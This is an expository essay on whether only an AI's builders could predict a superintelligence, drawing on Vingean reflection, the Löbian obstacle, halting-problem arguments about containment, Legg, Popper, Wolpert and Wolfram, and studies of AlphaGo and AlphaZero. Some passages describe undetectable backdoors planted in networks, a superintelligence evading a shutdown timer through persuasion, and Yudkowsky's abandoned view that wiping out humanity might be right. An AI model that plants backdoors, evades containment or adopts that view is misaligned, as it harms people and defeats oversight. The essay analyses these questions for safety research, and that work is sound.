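The idea that makers have special knowledge of what they make is older than computers. In 1656, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people can prove things in geometry because they draw the figures themselves, but can only guess at the causes of natural things. In 1710, the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico generalized this into the principle that the true and the made are interchangeable. He held that humans can fully know mathematics because they made it, but that only God, who made nature, fully knows it.

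Vico later extended the principle to history. He thought people could understand laws and customs because people had created them. An eighteenth-century scholar had not made Roman law, but he had the same kind of mind as the Romans who did. In this version, understanding depends on having a mind like the maker's. Outsiders could then understand a system that human engineers designed, but perhaps not one that an AI system designed.

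The inventor of a mathematical system may not know how it will behave, and other people may find out first. In 1970, the mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of squares that are either live or dead. At each step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. Conway conjectured that no pattern could keep growing forever, and he offered $50 to anyone who settled the question. Within months, a group at MIT led by Bill Gosper, working from the published rules, disproved the conjecture by finding a pattern that sends out a new moving shape every thirty steps without end.

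Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the general problem with a box that contains a very complicated machine. A ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory assumes that a person who knows exactly which machine is in the box also knows which chute the ball will come out of, but a real person with the full blueprint might be unable to work it out. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Conway was very uncertain about the consequences of his rules in this way, even though he knew the rules exactly.

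### Who counts as able to build

If "those able to build a superintelligence" means the particular people who built the first one, this view is hard to believe. A rival engineer who obtained and understood the plans could predict as much as they could, because prediction depends on knowing how the system works.

The claim is more plausible if "able to build" includes anyone who has the necessary theory, even if they lack the money. Soares and Fallenstein give an example that supports this reading. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued that gears could carry out a calculation, because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that no chess move follows necessarily from the position. He concluded that no mere machine could play chess. The Turk did have a man hidden inside it, but Poe was wrong about machines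 in general. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal method that lays out all possible continuations as a branching tree and works backwards from the final positions. No computer could search the whole tree, but anyone who understood the method could see that Poe's argument failed, even without a working chess machine.

The claim could also mean that only minds near the superintelligence's own level could guess. The ability to build one would then only be a sign of sufficient intelligence, and the claim would be the same as Vinge's principle, which rules out predicting exact actions but not results. If the claim covers results too, the novice who correctly expects Deep Blue to win is a counterexample. The ability to build would also be irrelevant, because a mind at the right level could make the same predictions about a system somebody else had built.

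An intelligence explosion would make the claim even stranger, because humans would build only the first system in the series. If only a system's makers can predict it, no human could predict the tenth. If knowing the theory needed to build a system is enough, humans might keep up, but only if they could follow the earlier systems' explanations and trust them. The claim could therefore exclude even the staff of AI companies, whom it first seems to favour.

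### Predicting from the creators' values

In his 1998 comments, Bostrom suggested a way to predict a superintelligence without knowing how it works. The people who create it should be able to influence its values, and its technology would let it make the world fit those values. One could therefore argue, he wrote, that predicting the world after the singularity only requires working out what the creators will value. He thought there might be fairly few plausible sets of values, each leading to its own final state, in which matter was arranged to produce as much as possible of what the creators valued. He called this the track hypothesis, because once events were on one of these tracks they would follow it to the end.

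A person who identified the right track might still know little about where it led. If the value was pleasure, she would have to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, and she might never imagine how that pleasure felt. Bostrom also made the prediction conditional on the creators making no serious mistake.

Suppose an outsider gives one company a 70% chance of building the first superintelligence and its only rival 30%, and knows exactly what values each would want it to have. If each company has only a 50% chance of giving it those values, the outsider can assign 35% to a superintelligence with the first company's intended values and 15% to one with its rival's. The remaining 50% goes to outcomes that neither company wants. Learning more about the companies' values would not help predict those outcomes, but learning more about their engineering might, and a builder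 could have an advantage there.

By 2012, Bostrom had identified at least three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. One relies on the competence of its designers. If they can reliably give a system the goal they choose, then anyone who knows who they are and what they want can predict what it will pursue, even before it exists. The forecaster does not need the designers' skill, so a journalist who had interviewed them at length could make this prediction as well as an engineer could.

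A superintelligence might also be predictable through inheritance. If engineers made a digital mind by copying a particular person's brain in fine detail, it might keep that person's motivations, perhaps even after enhancements made it superintelligent. The person's sister might then predict its behaviour better than the engineers could. But Bostrom warns that the copying, or later changes, could easily corrupt the original goals. The engineers would be better able than the sister to judge that risk.

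Bostrom's remaining way to predict a superintelligence is through instrumental convergence, which requires no knowledge of the system's design or creators. He thinks this method is more useful for more intelligent systems, because they are more likely to recognise which means would serve their goals.

None of these routes is open only to builders. A builder might not even be able to predict her own system through design competence. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence a goal that includes respect for humans might be difficult even for people who knew how to make it intelligent. He also thinks it would be easier to build an AI with the goal of counting grains of sand than one with human-like values. A company could therefore have everything it needed to build a superintelligence and still not know what the system's goals would be.

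### Approving a successor without knowing its actions

Even a designer who completely understood a superintelligence's design could not check it by listing everything the system would do. Soares and Fallenstein discuss this problem for an AI system that builds a smarter successor or rewrites itself. By Vinge's principle, the first system cannot work out everything its successor would do, so it has to judge the successor's design without knowing all of its actions. Soares and Fallenstein call this *Vingean reflection*.

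Researchers have studied the problem with mathematical models called tiling agents, which approve successors that meet the same standard as themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to LessWrong, the successor's observations, internal states and actions should appear in this theory only inside quantifiers, which are expressions such as "for every". The parent proves that, for every action, the successor will take it only after proving it safe. It does not prove the more specific claim that the successor will open a particular valve and that doing so is safe.

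The parent still has to infer that an action is safe from the fact that the successor has proved it safe. If both use the same system of logic, the parent would have to prove, within that system, that whatever the system proves is true. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows why it cannot. Under standard conditions, if a system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" for some statement *S*, it can also prove *S*. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1.

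A parent could avoid the contradiction by approving only successors that use a weaker logic than its own, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each successor would then need a weaker logic than the one before, whereas in an intelligence explosion each generation is supposed to be more capable than the last. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem the Löbian obstacle and report partial solutions. They also note similar difficulties in some models of agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs.

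In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky shows why ordinary confidence might not be enough. He wanted guarantees that would hold through a billion successive self-modifications. If failures are independent, a 90% chance of getting through all of them requires a failure rate of only about one in ten billion per modification. Nobody could establish a rate that low by testing alone.

A forecaster can manage with much less certainty, so the obstacle doesn't prevent a builder from making a well-informed guess, though it does affect what the guess could be about. The guarantee Yudkowsky wanted covered the criterion a system uses to choose its actions, not the consequences of those actions. So even his ideal builder would know what the system was trying to do without knowing how the world would turn out.

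He did not expect builders to reach this ideal by default. He expected instead that "researchers with shallow insights" would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly. Its values might change along the way, until it became smart enough to make them permanent. Such researchers could build a superintelligence without being able to guess what it would want.

### Written programs and trained networks

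Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the rule it used to compare positions. Developers of a neural network write a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goal directly.

Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. The developer wants it to turn 2 into 6. Starting from *w* = 1, the network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. The training procedure, which the developer wrote, raises *w* by a fifth of the error, to 1.8. The output is now 3.6, which is 2.4 too low, so the procedure raises *w* again, to 2.28. After many more steps, *w* is very close to 3, a number the developer never typed in.

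Anyone can see what a network with one weight has learned. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights, and its developers can read every one without knowing what they do together. Good scores don't show what the model has learned either. If the only training example is that 2 should become 6, "multiply by 3" and "add 4" both fit, but they give 30 and 14 for an input of 10. Similarly, good behaviour in training can fit more than one goal, as with the system whose goal might have been either satisfied customers or high survey scores.

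Automated search can also find solutions that nobody running it has imagined. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment, published in 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. A genetic algorithm repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best ones. Theirs arrived at a circuit that used the metal tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation of only the features that seemed relevant. Bird and Layzell had set up the whole experiment, but the result depended on other equipment in the room.

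In 2002, Yudkowsky still thought that human engineers probably couldn't build a completely alien mind, because they wouldn't understand it well enough to put it together. His September 2008 essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* recalls this argument and treats it as an excuse. If it were true, anyone able to build a mind would have some understanding of it, which would make builders much better predictors. But training can produce a mind that its builders don't understand. Natural selection is an even clearer example of building without understanding, since it produced human brains with no understanding at all.

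The developers of a trained system know some things that outsiders may not, such as what data they used and what they rewarded. But they have to learn much of the rest by testing the finished system, and outsiders could run the same tests if they had access.

### Yudkowsky's reversed predictions

Yudkowsky used his 1998 design to predict what a superintelligence would want as well as how fast it would improve. He distinguished arbitrary goals, which programmers or evolution had imposed, from logical goals, which a system could justify by reasoning. A superintelligence would redesign itself many times, and an arbitrary goal lost in any redesign would not return, whereas the system could always work out a logical goal again. He gave an 85% chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, logical goals would be certain to win in any seed AI that humans could design. He thought it "near-certain"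 that they would win in any case.

This prediction affected his advice to programmers. He wanted a seed AI to start without an imposed final goal. It would assume that something was worth doing and try to become intelligent enough to find out what it was. He warned against giving it goals such as serving humans, because the meanings of "serve" and "human" might change as the system rewrote itself.

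Yudkowsky also had an argument for ignoring the possibility that nothing was worth doing. He reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of his 2008 essays. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *V* the value of building a superintelligence if it does. If life is meaningless, every outcome is worth zero, so the expected value is

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *V*

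He thought he could always act as though life had a meaning, because the possibility that it had none gave him no reason to choose one action over another. He also thought that if a superintelligence wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was. He had assumed that a logic able to compel any mind to act was what people mean by "right".

Bostrom disagreed at the time. Yudkowsky (1998) quotes him, in an email exchange from December of that year, as being far from certain that a superintelligence would have to be moral. His objection, which required no knowledge of Yudkowsky's design, was that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why that should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence.

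Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realised that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. At first he thought this was a small problem he could fix by adding a fallback morality to the design. To do that, he had to work out how to express a morality in a program, and he credits this practical work with making the subject less mysterious to him.

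He rejected the whole design after he began to think of intelligence as an optimisation process, meaning any process that pushes the future into a narrow range of outcomes. This led him to accept what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis, and he then saw that his 1997 goal system would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This is presumably because a system still looking for its goal can go on collecting means forever. He was appalled that he had missed this for six years.

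Yudkowsky never had a working design, so a defender of the builders-only claim can reply that he was never one of the people who could guess. But in 1998 he had thought about the details far more than most of his critics, and the details made him more confident. The only way to know that he didn't qualify was to find the flaw in his reasoning. If people can only identify qualified builders once a superintelligence exists, the claim doesn't help anyone who wants advice beforehand.

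Yudkowsky's earlier and later views contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, even though he reached both by thinking about how a superintelligence would work. His change of mind doesn't prove that the later view is right, since there is still no superintelligence to check it against. But it is some support for the builders-only claim, because trying to write a morality into a program, even without finishing it, exposed problems that years of more abstract argument had not.

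### Following events from the leading edge

People have sometimes predicted a technology correctly without being able to build it. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells described aircraft dropping "atomic bombs" that destroyed cities. He had read the chemist Frederick Soddy on the enormous energy inside radioactive atoms. He got the details wrong, as his bombs kept exploding for days. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Other novelists made predictions that failed, and Wells may have been partly lucky, but he also had a good reason to think the energy was there.

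Wells knew less physics than Rutherford but more than most of his readers, and knowledge of AI also comes in degrees. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's discussion, preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon depends on the observer. A sailor at the top of a mast sees further than one on deck, though neither reaches the horizon. Chislenko thought the point had already arrived for most people, since nobody had an adequate model of how technology and society were developing together. He expected research organisations to build better models that would help people understand and predict more than they could unaided. On this view, someone able to build a superintelligence could predict some things better than most people, but no line would separate those who can guess from those who cannot.

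Sullivan made a similar point about people at the leading edge of technology. He found it implausible that people who constantly revise their ideas to keep up with new developments would be unable to follow a singularity as it happened, whether they were causing it or only watching closely. In his view, progress looks most bewildering to someone who does not keep up, like a chimpanzee watching early humans take over its territory.

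Following events is easier than forecasting them. A person who learns about each new system before the next one appears only has to predict one step at a time and can correct her mistakes as she goes. This works only if the steps come slowly enough. Sullivan accepted that beings who thought a thousand times faster than humans might overwhelm them. Such a being would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, so a human engineer who went home for the night could be more than a year behind by morning, even if she had built the first version.

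## What mathematical proofs rule out, and for whom

An engineer who falls a year behind an AI overnight could solve that practical problem by slowing the machine down. But some writers think mathematics proves that a superintelligence would be unpredictable even at a slower speed. Such a proof could apply to a system's builders as well as to outsiders, since knowing the design doesn't help anyone do what is logically impossible. What the existing theorems rule out depends on what each one assumes about the predictor and the prediction.

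### A program that does the opposite

Suppose someone claims to have a program, Oracle, that can predict any other program. Given the text of a program that prints either "left" or "right", Oracle names the word it will print. A sceptic can refute the claim by writing a program called Contrary, which works as follows:

1. Contrary runs Oracle on Contrary's own text.
2. Oracle answers "left" or "right".
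3. Contrary prints the other word.

Any answer Oracle gives is wrong, and if it never answers, it has made no prediction. The first step is possible because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own text. Mathematicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's 1891 proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of two symbols. Cantor built a missing sequence by going down the diagonal of the list and changing each symbol.

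Contrary defeats only Oracle. A second predictor could run Oracle, reverse the answer and be right about Contrary every time. Someone could also write a prediction on paper and seal it in an envelope, and Contrary couldn't deliberately falsify it unless it could reproduce that person's reasoning. The argument therefore applies to predictors that the system can consult or copy. A superintelligence might well be able to simulate the people trying to predict it, but the proof doesn't establish that it could.

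Even a published prediction can come true. Suppose that when a pollster predicts a candidate will get *x*% of the vote, some supporters grow complacent and the candidate gets (60 − 0.2*x*)%. If the pollster publishes 50%, the candidate gets 50%. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that some accurate figure always exists if voters react smoothly to the forecast. Contrary has only two options and jumps from one to the other, so no published prediction of its choice can be accurate.

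### Checking every program

The halting problem is to work out whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that no method can do this correctly for every program and every input. Any proposed method would be wrong about a version of Contrary that runs forever when the method predicts it will finish, and finishes when the method predicts it won't. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what programs compute, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Rice's result doesn't cover questions about a program's text, some of which are easy to answer, such as how many lines it has.

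In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagined a program that runs a second program and harms people only if the second one finishes. A perfect test for harm would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so they concluded that no such test exists and that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence able to run any program.

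*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the standard reply. The theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but people want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write programs to be easier to check, and they have proved that at least one operating system meets its specification.

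Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argued that such proofs work only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. But a machine that can run any program may still have some predictable behaviour. A desktop computer plugged into a timer that cuts the power after an hour will stop within the hour, whatever it is running. A superintelligence might find a way around the timer, but that depends on engineering and persuasion, which the halting problem doesn't cover.

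In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the standard reply, noting that people make reliable calculators even though no general method can decide whether a program will behave like one. But they think the theorem still puts a burden on developers. They argue that because language models with external memory can already simulate any program, a developer who claims such a system is safe has to show that its dangerous behaviour doesn't depend on what it simulates.

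The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A machine with 100 bits of memory and no outside input has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Anyone could therefore find out whether it halts by waiting. At 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, however, the wait could be about 40,000 years, so this method has little practical use.

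As with the Game of Life, knowing a program's design may not be enough to predict what it will do. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the Turing machines that, among all those with the same number of states, write the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. When they published, nobody had proved which five-state machine was the busy beaver, because about 40 candidates seemed to run forever but nobody could prove that they did. An online group completed the proof in 2024, confirming that it is a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. One six-state machine is fully described by a table with twelve entries, but whether it halts depends on an unsolved problem resembling the Collatz conjecture, an open question about whole numbers.

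The halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out a checker that works on every program, whether it is used by outsiders, builders or the AI itself, but a proof about one particular system may still be possible. Builders have a better chance of finding such a proof because they can choose a design that is easy to check. Companies that train large neural networks have mostly chosen designs for their performance.

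### Predictors as complex as what they predict

Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that no simple method can learn to predict every system.

Legg measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. "01" repeated a thousand times has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a thousand coin tosses can rarely be shortened much, so its complexity is usually about a thousand bits. In his model, a predictor receives the sequence so far and outputs a prediction of the next symbol. It counts as having learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time and data it needs.

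Suppose a predictor is 1,000 bits long. As with Contrary, someone can write a program that runs the predictor at every step and outputs the opposite of its prediction. If the extra instructions take 50 bits, the resulting sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong, so it cannot learn all sequences with complexity up to 1,050 bits. In general, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about as complex as the most complex of them. Predicting with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because the program can output whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability.

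If a superintelligence is far more complex than a person and her notes combined, that person cannot have a method for predicting every system of that complexity. But she may need to predict only one of them. Legg shows that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences, such as a million random bits followed by zeros forever. A predictor that always outputs 0 will make about half a million errors, all within the random bits.

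He also proves that the sequences that only complex predictors can learn are practically impossible to compute. A single short predictor can learn the output of any machine that, from some point on, produces its *n*th symbol in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The predictor tries every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each and follows the first one that fits the symbols so far. Any computer that acts in the real world would meet the condition, because it cannot take exponentially longer over each successive action. But after 100 symbols, the predictor would need about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps to predict the next one, which would take even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer nearly 400 years.

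Legg's theorem doesn't rule out a simple method learning to predict a particular superintelligence. The amount of computation required is a much more serious obstacle. A complete copy of the system would be complex enough to predict it, so the builders and anyone else with a copy have an advantage.

Another of Legg's results is especially a problem for builders. For any complexity level above about 1,000 bits, by his estimate, ordinary mathematics cannot prove that any particular predictor can learn every sequence up to that level. Suppose such a proof existed for a million bits. A short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor it was about. The program would be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because a predictor that general must have a complexity of about a million bits. Builders might therefore create an extremely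 general learning system and be unable to prove how general it was. Legg concluded that developing such systems would have to become mainly experimental.

### Knowing tomorrow's discoveries today

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no predictor can foresee the growth of its own knowledge. In the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, he wrote that this growth strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict it by scientific methods. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history either.

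Popper argued, much as Deutsch did, that anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. Calculating faster doesn't solve this, because a machine predicting all its own future results would have to include the results of that calculation. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has a similar difficulty. He takes a year to write about the first day of his life, so he falls further behind the longer he writes. Popper applied his argument to individual people, machines and whole societies of predictors.

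The proof doesn't rule out one mind predicting what another will learn. A teacher can predict that her pupils will know Pythagoras' theorem by June because she already knows it. A superintelligence might foresee human discoveries in the same way. People would be in a worse position to foresee its discoveries, since they would have to know things that nobody knows yet. They could still predict that a discovery will happen. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, so mathematicians can expect somebody to find a prime larger than the current record without knowing which number it will be.

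Popper's argument counts against the claim that only an AI's builders could predict it. A company's models in three years will depend partly on techniques its researchers haven't invented yet, and if they could describe those techniques now, they could already use them. Popper accepted that people can predict social developments that don't depend on new knowledge. For example, an economist can predict that a rent ceiling will cause a housing shortage.

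Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar idea to argue that nobody can reliably predict whether a highly intelligent system will be safe. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will end without going through it. If humans had a simple method for predicting whether the system would act safely, the system could apply that method to itself and skip the deliberation. They conclude that no such method exists.

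They admit that they cannot derive their assumption from first principles, and it seems too strong. A person deciding between two job offers doesn't know which she will choose, but she may be certain that she won't kill either employer. If a system could choose only from a list of safe actions, both it and its builders could know that its choice would be safe, even though it would still have to deliberate about which action to take.

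### Two machines that predict each other

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) reached related limits without assuming anything about how the predictor works. His "inference device" is anything that can be set up to answer a yes-or-no question, such as a computer making a forecast, a scientist reading an instrument or a person remembering the past. To infer a quantity in his sense, the device must have, for each value the quantity could take, a setting that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

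Wolpert proved that every device has some question it cannot answer reliably. A simple example is "Will your answer to this question be no?", because either answer would be false. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does storing the correct answer in the device beforehand. The limit holds under any laws of physics. Wolpert thinks this refutes, in a limited sense, Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that a mind with complete knowledge of the present could predict the entire future.

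He also proved that two devices cannot infer each other if people can set up each one independently. Suppose a human and a superintelligence could each infer the other's answers. Someone could then set up the human to give the same answer as the superintelligence, and the superintelligence to give the opposite of the human's answer. Their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

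By Wolpert's theorem, at most one of two predictors can infallibly predict the other, but the theorem doesn't imply that it must be the more intelligent one. Suppose a lamp lights when a superintelligence answers yes, and has a switch that reverses it so that it lights when the answer is no. The lamp meets Wolpert's definition of inferring the superintelligence, so the superintelligence cannot infer the lamp. If the superintelligence is asked whether the reversed lamp will be on, answering yes turns the lamp off and answering no turns it on.

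The lamp gives no advance warning, because Wolpert's definition doesn't require the answer to come before the event. This is partly why his theorems are so general. They mean that neither builders nor a superintelligence could be infallible about everything, including themselves. But Wolpert also proved that, for any single question, some possible device could infer the answer, although this doesn't mean anyone could build it. The results above also don't rule out predictions that are right most of the time.

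### Having to run the program

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, thinks many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to find out what they will do after *n* steps is to work through all the steps. If a superintelligence's thinking were irreducible, even a builder who understood every line of its code would have to run it to find out what it would do.

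Wolfram's main examples are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour patterns, and the rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible rules. Starting from one black cell, the pattern can spread one cell in each direction at every step, so working out the first 1,024 steps takes about a million cell updates.

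Some complicated-looking patterns have shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. This produces intricate nested triangles, but a formula gives any row without computing the earlier rows. Row 1,024, for example, has two black cells with 2,047 white ones between them. Under rule 30, the pattern looks random and nobody knows a comparable shortcut. In 2019, Wolfram offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether one exists for the middle column.

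Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, call Wolfram's claim that most systems have no shortcut a conjecture. They also find his definition of irreducibility too strict, because someone could avoid the original steps by calculating a slightly altered version of every row and correcting the last one, which nobody would call a real shortcut. They instead define a process as irreducible if every way of finding step *n* follows approximately the same path. They prove that no method can reach step *n* of such a process faster than simulating it, but leave open whether any of the 256 rules meets their definition.

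Other parts of the theory have been proved. Zwirn and Delahaye use an established theorem about running times to prove that nobody can greatly speed up a machine that can run every program, so there is no general way to get programs' results much faster than by running them. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, another of the 256, can carry out any computation, so the halting problem applies to some questions about its long-run behaviour. These proofs don't show that a particular AI system is irreducible, yet Yampolskiy lists Wolfram's idea alongside Rice's theorem as if both were established results.

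*Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that a faster computer can predict even an irreducible process by running the same steps more quickly. Irreducibility would therefore prevent prediction by outsiders who had no copy of the superintelligence, and by builders whose copy ran no faster than the original. The superintelligence itself also could not skip ahead in its own thinking.

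Irreducibility also depends on the level of detail. Yampolskiy quotes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who grouped the cells of cellular automata into blocks and looked for simpler rules that the blocks followed. They found that some irreducible processes become predictable at this larger scale, because the simpler rules reproduce the overall pattern without the fine detail. This is like predicting the result of a chess game without predicting the moves, but no theorem about cellular automata can establish whether humanity's fate would be predictable in the same way.

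### A more useful theorem

People deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence would benefit from 99% reliable answers to a few questions about that one system. They would not need a method that works for every program or is never wrong. A theorem ruling out even 99% reliable answers would be much more troubling than any of those above. It might show that no practical test can predict better than chance which systems trained in a certain way will act against their developers. A reassuring theorem would show that the chance of such behaviour is low across a wide range of situations. Nobody has proved either kind of theorem for a leading AI model.

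The closest result to the troubling theorem comes from cryptography. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a network misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains certain simple networks can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the training data and every weight. The person who planted it can predict misbehavior that an outsider with full access to the network cannot.

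In this case, the builder can provably predict something that outsiders can't, but only because she hid it on purpose. If ordinary training produced a similar flaw by accident, nobody would know the trigger, so the developer would have no more warning than anyone else.

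## What superhuman chess and Go programs show

Chess and Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years, so they provide some evidence about how well people could predict a superintelligence, though no known theorem settles the question. If results remain predictable as the capability gap widens, people should be able to say who will win even when they can't guess the moves. If humans are cognitively closed to the ideas of much stronger players, they should fail to learn from the programs' moves however long they study them.

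### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, which it won, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, further in than professionals thought worthwhile so early. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, records that several of AlphaGo's moves that day surprised the expert commentators. Google Arts & Culture quotes a Go player as saying that move 37 went against all conventional teaching. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move changed his mind and AlphaGo was surely creative.

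AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. DeepMind first trained the move-suggesting network on games between human experts, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play each move. It put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000, a figure that *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) attributes to the AlphaGo team. AlphaGo played the move because further training, in games against itself, and a search through possible continuations had given it a high value.

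David Silver, who led the research, looked up the figure after the game. Beforehand, his team could have said that AlphaGo would try to win, and roughly how strong it was, but not that it would play move 37. Running a second copy might not have revealed the move either. Bailey notes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo's search sampled moves partly at random, so an identical copy could in principle have chosen differently. Move 37 therefore fits Vinge's principle well and doesn't support the idea that builders can foresee particular actions.

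Most people also got the result wrong. Lee had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, said experts had thought a victory over a top professional was ten years away. Outsiders were judging AlphaGo mainly by its games against the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, but it had improved since then. DeepMind had better measurements because it could test each new version against the last. A novice can predict that the stronger player will win only if somebody has measured which player is stronger.

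Lee's only win, in the fourth game, came from his unexpected move 78. AlphaGo's network had also given that move about a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and AlphaGo played badly after it.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports finding many human chess concepts in the numbers inside the program's network. A system can apparently arrive at some of the same ideas as people without seeing a human game.

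Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero, which seldom found the relevant moves, could learn from examples of it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27% of the remainder because those patterns fitted human games about as well as AlphaZero's.

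Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to find the best move in a set of positions, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
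|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Before they were taught, some of the world's best players chose the superhuman program's move in 25% of the hard positions, far more often than if they had guessed at random among about thirty legal moves. They would agree with the program much more often over a whole game, because many positions have an obvious best move, such as recapturing a queen.

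In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the analysis. The grandmaster had solved none of the four positions for this concept before being taught it, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

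The study was small, and no comparison group practised on hard positions without the teaching. Schut and colleagues accept that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Any such set of changes with a total gain of eleven positions has a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

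*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes some of the failures. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. One grandmaster found the right move for a concept before the teaching but afterwards missed the right move for the same concept in a new position, apparently because they valued material more than AlphaZero did.

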